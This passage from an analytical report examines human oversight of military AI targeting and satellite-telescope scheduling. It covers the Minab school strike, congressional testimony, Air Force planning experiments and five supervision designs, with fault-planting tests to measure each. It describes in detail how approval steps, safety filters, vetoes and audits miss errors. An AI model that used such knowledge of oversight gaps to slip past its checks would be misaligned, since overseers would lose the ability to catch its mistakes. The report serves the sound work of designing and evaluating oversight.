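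In principle, this process allows far more time than a Patriot crew has. But the most thorough check happens only after a reviewer notices something odd, and a reviewer with outdated information may have no reason to be suspicious.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 people were killed, most of them children, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

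There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. An Associated Press investigation reached that conclusion, and sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the military's early damage assessments also indicated American responsibility. As of 17 September, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation.

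Explanations of why it happened rest largely on leaks. According to reports summarised by the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that wrongly labelled the school a military target. Staff apparently did not recheck the label adequately against newer images or other sources. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures: staff missed an analyst's years-old note about changes at the site, and the military's information systems were not properly connected.

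A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, reports that the mission concluded American forces meant to hit that building and were reckless in failing to verify what it was. This is a serious finding by independent experts, but it is not a criminal conviction. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

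None of these accounts establishes that AI selected the school. Albergotti's unnamed sources blame human analysts for missing publicly available information about the school and changes in satellite images. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Central Command declined to comment on AI while the investigation was pending. People close to the campaign might want to protect a valued system, so their denials do not settle what role AI played.

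Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because satellite images showed that someone had added walls and a separate entrance. Software might well have spotted those changes, but a person would still have had to run the comparison and act on the result.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that even if people created the faulty intelligence, AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make decisions. Reports attributing the inadequate recheck to the war's fast-moving first phase give this argument some support. But the analyst's note was years old, so the military also had plenty of time to correct the entry before the war and did not.

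Satellites had already photographed the changes, so better sensor tasking alone would not have saved the school. The failure came between the image and the target list. A planner that rewards information gain might make such an error harder to find. If the database records a building as a confirmed barracks, the planner will assign little value to another look and will point the satellite elsewhere.

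### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She questioned whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes.

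Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said fast decisions can make it hard to tell whether anyone exercised meaningful judgment before a strike. A commander could comply with Directive 3000.09 and still be unable to prove that anyone had thought hard about the strike.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. Small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different recommendations. That makes an approver's experience less useful, because a system that has given reliable advice may not do so in a slightly different case.

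Expert testimony of this kind can identify where oversight might fail, but measuring how often it does takes experiments or records from actual operations.

### Attack plans in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has published some measurements from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first sprint, in April 2025, serving operators, companies and military software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building prototype decision tools, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The second took place there in August, and the Air Force had released initial results from a third by January 2026.

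In the second and third experiments, software generated courses of action, which are detailed options for using the available forces. In the third, these options had to account for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces.

| Measure | Software | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce recommendations | Under 10 seconds | Much longer; a general put the software's advantage at about 400 times |
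| DASH 2: number of options | 30 times as many | Baseline |
| DASH 3: time to produce a course of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| DASH 3: options judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best software | 48% |

The DASH 2 time and option count come from Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, and the speed comparison comes from Breaking Defense (2025). The DASH 3 figures come from the U.S. Air Force, which also described the software as "up to 90%" faster. Cutting 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95%, so the 90% figure may refer to a different comparison.

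The 97% is also the result for the best software, while the 48% appears to describe people in general. A fairer test would compare the best software with the best human planners. Still, the gap is wide. More than half of the human options were unworkable under these conditions, which undermines the idea that a plan is safe because people wrote it.

Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the work, did not identify the judges when he gave these figures. The comparison could be biased if the judges knew which plans came from software or if the companies' staff helped score them. Scores from independent officers who did not know where each plan came from would be much stronger evidence.

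Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (made-up information) during DASH 3, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. Subtle errors may be harder for an approver to catch, because a route that leaves an aircraft slightly short of fuel looks like any other route, whereas an invented airbase is easy to reject.

Some of the plans in DASH 2 would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude said people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Checking them properly could use up most of the time saved. Reviewing 30 options at one minute each takes half an hour, longer than the 19 minutes people needed to write a course of action in DASH 3. A busy officer will look at only the top few, so the software's ranking will determine which options people review at all.

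Captain Sochia reported five or six taskings in the time of one, which suggests how much of the speed gain remains once people are involved. That is a large improvement, but far less than 400-fold. If the two figures describe similar work, the human part of the job now takes up nearly all of the time, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect in air planning.

A viable plan can also have the wrong target. A plan to strike the school in Minab could have had enough fuel, a safe route and a suitable missile. A high viability score is therefore weak evidence that the information behind a plan is correct, which is often what an approver most needs to question.

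### Does faster planning free time for judgment?

The military argues that software does the laborious work and leaves people free to think. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* quotes Colonel Jonathan Zall, who describes the aim as "fusing operator judgment with AI speed". If a plan takes one minute to write instead of 19, an officer working to the same deadline has 18 more minutes to question it. The officer may also be less tired after spending less time gathering data from several screens.

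Critics reply that commanders will use the time to approve more plans or strike sooner. Commanders could give 19 one-minute approvals in the same 19 minutes. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of relying too heavily on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". Shanahan is hardly hostile to the technology, and laboratory evidence on automation bias supports his concern.

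Both sides may be right, one about the period before a war and the other about the war itself. A staff preparing for a possible war can use the time saved to recheck old targets. Once the war starts, the same staff may have a thousand targets to get through in a day.

Better records could show whether faster planning more often frees time for judgment or shortens review. The software could log when each plan appeared, when the reviewer opened it, what evidence the reviewer looked at, how old that evidence was, and when the decision became irreversible. In the first case, review time per plan should stay level or rise after a headquarters adopts the software. In the second, it should fall, most sharply on the busiest days.

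The circuit-board experiment showed that time alone does not prove a review was good. An exercise could measure quality directly by planting errors in a target list, such as a former barracks that one database now lists as a clinic. One group of teams would plan without the software, a second would use it with the original deadline, and a third would use it with the deadline shortened by the time it saved. The organisers would assign teams at random and count the errors each team caught and the valid targets it wrongly rejected.

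The exercise would not need to be very large. If each group faced 100 planted errors, and the second group caught 70% while the third caught 50%, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 13 points, or somewhat more if teams varied a lot in skill. Comparing the second group with the first would show whether the extra review time improved on the old process. A Space Force unit could run the same test on telescope schedules, using outdated orbits as the planted errors.

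## Designs that move or narrow the approval step

People can oversee a planner without approving each observation. They can approve its objectives, limit what it may do, object before a change takes effect, review only certain tasks, or audit completed plans. All five designs need fewer human decisions than approving every allocation, and all let some errors through.

An invented example makes these designs easier to compare. A network of 20 telescopes operates for ten hours a night, and each telescope makes one observation a minute, for a total of 12,000. A telescope in Hawaii is doing routine catalogue work, which includes hourly checks on a friendly communications satellite that the command has to protect, most recently at 00:55. At 01:00 the planner receives a report that a foreign satellite has manoeuvred, and it assigns the Hawaii telescope to follow it until 04:00. The protected satellite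 would then go unobserved for more than three hours, and nobody would notice if another satellite approached it.

Each of the 180 observations of the foreign satellite looks sensible by itself, so a person could approve them all without learning what the telescope had stopped doing. The planner makes 60 such reassignments during the night.

| Design | What a person decides | Human decisions per night |
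|---|---|---|
| Approval of every allocation | Whether each observation may go ahead | 12,000 |
| Objectives and priorities | What the network should achieve and what matters most | About 40 |
| Preset limits | What the planner must always or never do | None, once someone has set 15 limits |
| Time-limited veto | Whether to stop a reassignment | None required, but 60 chances to object |
| Review of exceptions | Whether a flagged reassignment may go ahead | 10 |
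| Audit | Whether a completed reassignment was sound | 10 |

### Approving objectives and priorities

Under this design, an officer approves a goal, such as keeping custody of the foreign satellite, and sets its priority, and the planner works out the observations. MACHINA's users wanted this kind of control, and DARPA's "aggregate" oversight may turn out to be similar. The officer can catch a goal that no longer matters or a priority entered wrongly.

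In the example, the officer would probably approve the new goal at once. The request does not mention the protected satellite, which the software treats like any other object in the catalogue.

Giving the protected satellite a high priority would help, but would not guarantee it a look. In the earlier scoring example, following a satellite that had just manoeuvred was worth 7.2. Suppose the protected satellite has a priority of 5 and a 0.9 chance of success. Its orbit is well known, so a look yields only 0.5 units of information and is worth 5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25. The planner will not return to it until a look would yield more than 1.6 units, which could take far longer than an hour.

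Clare, Cummings and colleagues found a similar side effect in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. They used MIT's four-vehicle simulation to test three versions of a planner on 30 people. One version had fixed priorities, one let operators choose a single priority from five, and one let them choose any combination. When operators put searching new ground first, the vehicles stopped actively tracking targets they had already found.

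Operators who could combine priorities better understood what was happening in the mission. But control over priorities made no significant difference to how much ground the vehicles searched or how many targets they found, tracked or destroyed. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) also reports that operators limited to one priority did better on individual goals, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke the rules of engagement by destroying a target without permission. A person had to approve every weapon launch, so those violations apparently also got past an approval step.

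Operators can also delegate a whole task. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), 12 video-game players worked in pairs, with each pair sharing three or five simulated drones. In one condition they could call "plays", such as watching a building or a road, and the software flew the drones and pointed the cameras. They scored 66% overall with plays and 62% under manual control, which was not a significant difference. In the city, they attacked a target in about half the time when using plays. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that one operator using plays could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. People can therefore direct several vehicles by setting goals, but a good score on assigned tasks does not measure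 whether a play left something else uncovered.

A priority can also outlast the reason for it. If an officer raises one for a diplomatic visit on Monday, it may still affect where telescopes point on Friday. With an expiry time, it would lapse unless someone renewed it. However, if 30 objectives each expired every four hours, officers would face about 75 renewals in a ten-hour night and might approve them all without reviewing them. Setting each priority to expire when the reason for it ends, such as when the visit is over, would create less work.

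### Limits set in advance

A priority makes a look at a satellite more likely, but a limit can guarantee it. The command could require a successful look at every protected satellite at least every 90 minutes. Before 02:25, the planner would then have to turn the Hawaii telescope back for a minute or give the job to another site. This would work without anyone paying attention at the time, as long as someone had already put the satellite on the protected list.

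The US Air Force's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme developed limits of this kind for satellites that fly close to other satellites. In the design that Hobbs and colleagues described in 2025, a trained neural network proposes a movement, and a filter checks it before the satellite moves. The filter can enforce 14 limits at once, including a safe distance from other spacecraft, a minimum battery charge and a ban on pointing sensitive instruments at the sun. If a command would breach a limit, one version of the filter changes it as little as possible. In simplified form, it chooses the command u that minimises

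‖u − u*‖², while keeping hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every limit i

Here u* is the network's proposed command, x is the state of the satellite, and hᵢ is the margin remaining on limit i. For the telescope rule, the margin would be 90 minus the number of minutes since the last successful look. A scheduler would have to act well before the margin reached zero, in case clouds blocked the first attempt.

An operator using the STARS screen could choose among plans, rank the limits, change their values or switch them off. A timeline would show when and why the filter had intervened. The researchers tested the control software and the filters, mostly in simulation, but they did not test the screen, which they show only in mock-ups. Their work is evidence that software can enforce limits, but not that operators will choose good limits or remember to switch a limit back on.

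A controller adapted from the STARS research has since flown on a small satellite, as Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the sun. When the sun came too close to the assigned direction, the controller turned the sensor away. It never broke the sun limit, but after about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement. A telescope that turned back to the protected satellite might likewise lose track of the one that had manoeuvred. Such a limit lets the command decide beforehand which satellite to risk losing track of, but it does not add the capacity to watch both.

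A planner can also come to depend on its filter. The STARS team found that networks trained with a filter relied on it to correct risky behaviour unless the training penalised each intervention. A command should therefore track how often the filter intervenes. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) cites a simulation in which a learned policy never triggered its safety filter and imaged slightly more targets than a rule-based policy, which triggered the filter at a rate of 6.85%.

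The filter will accept harmful plans that break none of its limits. If the protected satellite is missing from the list, the filter will accept the Hawaii reassignment every time. Officers can add a limit after each failure, but a long list may leave the planner with no schedule that satisfies every limit, which is one reason to rank the limits.

### A veto with a deadline

A time-limited veto is management by exception with a set waiting period before each reassignment. An officer who sees the notice of a planned reassignment can use information missing from the planner's data, such as that the protected satellite is about to carry important traffic. The notice has to list the observations the reassignment would displace.

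The veto also works only if the officer sees the notice before the window closes. If the window is five minutes and the officer checks the screen every 15 minutes, the chance of seeing the notice in time is one in three. If the officer recognises the problem in 60% of the notices they see, the veto stops only 20% of such reassignments. A 15-minute window would raise that to 60%, but in two of the ten simulated MACHINA launches the orbit estimate would have expired before the window closed, and in a third launch it would have expired less than half a minute after.

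Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, notes that militaries had until then used supervision by veto only for brief defensive situations with predictable targets, such as a barrage of rockets. Rocket fire gives a crew good reason to stay alert, but a telescope supervisor would have to stay alert through months of quiet nights. Even in a short laboratory mission, Cummings and Mitchell's 30-second veto led to more attacks on friendly targets than management by consent did.

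Observation is easier to reverse than air defence because a telescope can turn back. The planner could start following the foreign satellite immediately and leave the veto open until 01:55, when the next look at the protected satellite is due. An officer who checked every 15 minutes would have at least three chances to see the notice, and waiting for a veto would not delay the tracking. This would not work for a radar or a patrol aircraft if the first look alone would reveal the observer's interest.

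A command could also require explicit approval for the riskiest changes, instead of treating silence as approval. The software would then need a way to recognise those changes.

### Reviewing only the exceptions

A filter can send unusual or high-consequence tasks to a person and let the rest run. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose such a filter for Brazil's armed forces in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*. Language-model agents would gather data, assess threats and recommend actions. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems.

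The proposal has four permission levels. Agents doing administrative work could write reports with little supervision, and agents doing strategic work could produce only analyses and scenarios. Agents at the operational level could propose courses of action, but a commander would have to approve them. Agents at the tactical level could issue alerts and suggestions, while people kept direct control of anything that affected a weapon.

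The proposal lists reallocating space-surveillance assets as an example of what an agent might recommend, so the Hawaii reassignment would probably need approval. But it does not define how large a change must be to count as affecting an operational system. If changing a telescope's next target counts, all 12,000 observations would still need approval. If only longer reassignments count, one person would receive a request about every ten minutes, which is manageable. The architecture has not been built, but the researchers plan to test a prototype in a simulated exercise.

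A narrower filter reduces the work further, but the filter itself can miss errors. Suppose that in ten nights the planner makes 600 reassignments, of which 30 are bad. The filter flags 100, including 20 of the bad ones, and the reviewer stops 15 of those 20. Half of the bad reassignments still go ahead, 10 of them without human review. However, the filter raises the share of bad reassignments among those reviewed from one in 20 to one in five, and people generally notice faults more often when faults are common.

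The filter's most serious weakness is that it misses errors the planner does not detect. In Clare and colleagues' experiment, the alert for a new plan sounded only if the planner scored that plan at least 5% better than the current one. This spares operators trivial interruptions, but it draws their attention to plans that score well rather than plans that may be wrong. The Hawaii reassignment would score well. A filter based on the planner's confidence would also miss the error, because the planner assigns no uncertainty to either satellite's position.

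Engineers can reduce this problem by building the filter separately from the planner. For the small-satellite test, engineers trained a "watchdog" model on simulated runs to predict the controller's performance from activity inside its neural network. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the controller stopped meeting its pointing requirement. One flight is too little data to show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms. The watchdog also predicts success only at the tasks engineers have specified, so if nobody has specified that the protected satellite needs an hourly look, it will not flag a missed one. Sending the reviewer a few randomly chosen unflagged reassignments would give them some chance of finding what the filter misses.

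The command also has to decide which tasks need no review. Schaffner argues that automation suits sensors used for narrow questions and clear targets, while open-ended surveillance with changing tasks needs human judgment. AI has become much better at open-ended work since 2016, but the distinction remains useful. Whether a known object is in its expected orbit is a narrow question, but working out why a satellite manoeuvred may require political knowledge that the software does not have.

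The consequences of a mistake also matter. In a July 2025 test, NASA software on an Earth-observing satellite analysed the view ahead and chose where to point an instrument in under 90 seconds, without human involvement. One purpose of the technology is to avoid photographing clouds, so a mistake may do no more than waste a picture.

Whitney and Melville propose widening the exemptions gradually. Operators would first approve each of a satellite's actions, then approve each type of action in advance as they came to trust it. Whitney and Melville have not yet tried either stage. For the telescopes, a command might exempt swaps between two catalogue objects but still require approval for anything that takes a telescope off its round for more than an hour.

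### Auditing completed plans

An auditor can spend longer on a plan than someone who has to approve it beforehand, and also knows what happened afterwards. The morning after the Hawaii reassignment, an auditor could see the three-hour gap, ask whether another telescope had been free, and find out whether anything had approached the protected satellite.

Audits are best at revealing patterns. In Whitney and Melville's project, a neural network chose among three actions for a small satellite: drifting, charging its batteries or slowing its reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft. The researchers sampled its choices across many combinations of battery charge and wheel speed. At first the choices looked random, even when the right one was obvious, as with a nearly empty battery. After more training, it kept choosing to drift whatever the conditions. Someone approving one action at a time might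 have found each decision to drift reasonable.

The network then ran in orbit without authority to command the satellite, so its mistakes could do no harm. After launch, the researchers discovered that some measurements, including wheel speeds, were reaching the network in the wrong columns. Such an audit depends on good records, but to save bandwidth the team had at one point stopped sending down most of the input data, which made it hard to match the network's choices to the conditions it was responding to.

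Random sampling finds common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. If a share e of reassignments has a particular fault, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of reassignments have a fault, an audit of ten a night has a 40% chance of including a faulty one on the first night and a 97% chance within a week. If only 1% have the fault, the audit needs about 300 samples, or 30 nights, for a 95% chance. By then the planner would have produced about 18 faulty reassignments. These figures hold only if the auditor recognises the fault every time.

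An audit done after the planner is in use comes too late to prevent the first failure. An adversary could approach the protected satellite on the first night, and the audit might not find the gap until a month later. A command could instead audit the planner before giving it any authority, by running it on records of past nights or alongside the existing scheduler. That would expose mistakes that recur in ordinary conditions, though perhaps not one that appears only in a crisis. A command can also search the whole log for long gaps instead of relying on a sample, as long as it knows which satellites to search for.

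### Measuring whether a design works

Planted faults would allow a fair comparison of the five designs, but the test has to suit where each one puts the human decision.

| Design | Fault to plant | What counts as an override | Delay to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and priorities | An outdated or mistyped priority | A priority that someone changes or refuses | From an event to the change in priority it calls for |
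| Preset limits | One plan that breaks a limit and one harmful plan that breaks none | A filter intervention, or a limit that someone switches off | From the filter's intervention to a workable schedule |
| Time-limited veto | A reassignment that drops a protected satellite | A veto, as a share of the notices that someone opened | From the notice to the moment someone opens it |
| Review of exceptions | The same fault, in flagged and unflagged reassignments | A rejection, as a share of flagged and of all reassignments | From the flag to the decision |
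| Audit | A fault that recurs over several nights | A completed plan that the auditor judges unsound | From the first fault to its discovery |

Braga and colleagues propose measuring the override rate and the time to approval, and they class both as the cost of human oversight. Those figures would show how much work the approval step creates, but overriding a bad recommendation is a benefit. The proposal would also compare the agents' recommendations with those of experts. If the testers recorded which bad recommendations reviewers rejected, they could also calculate the share of bad recommendations that reviewers catch.

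Testers should report how often people wrongly stop sound plans as well as how often they catch faulty ones, since an officer who vetoed every reassignment would catch every fault. They should also measure surveillance results, such as the longest time each protected satellite went without a successful observation. In the Hawaii example, a design that cut that gap from more than three hours to 90 minutes would have helped even if its override rate was zero.

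If reviewers are about equally skilled, 60 planted faults per design would usually be enough to tell a 50% catch rate from a 75% one, but telling 50% from 60% would take nearly 400.

The testers should then repeat the exercise with twice and five times as many reassignments but the same number of staff. Under the veto, the share of unopened notices would probably rise first. With exception review, managers might be tempted to make the filter flag fewer tasks, so the testers should keep planting faults among the unflagged ones. Preset limits should add little human work as the network grows, but they may become harder for the planner to satisfy all at once, and operators may start switching them off.
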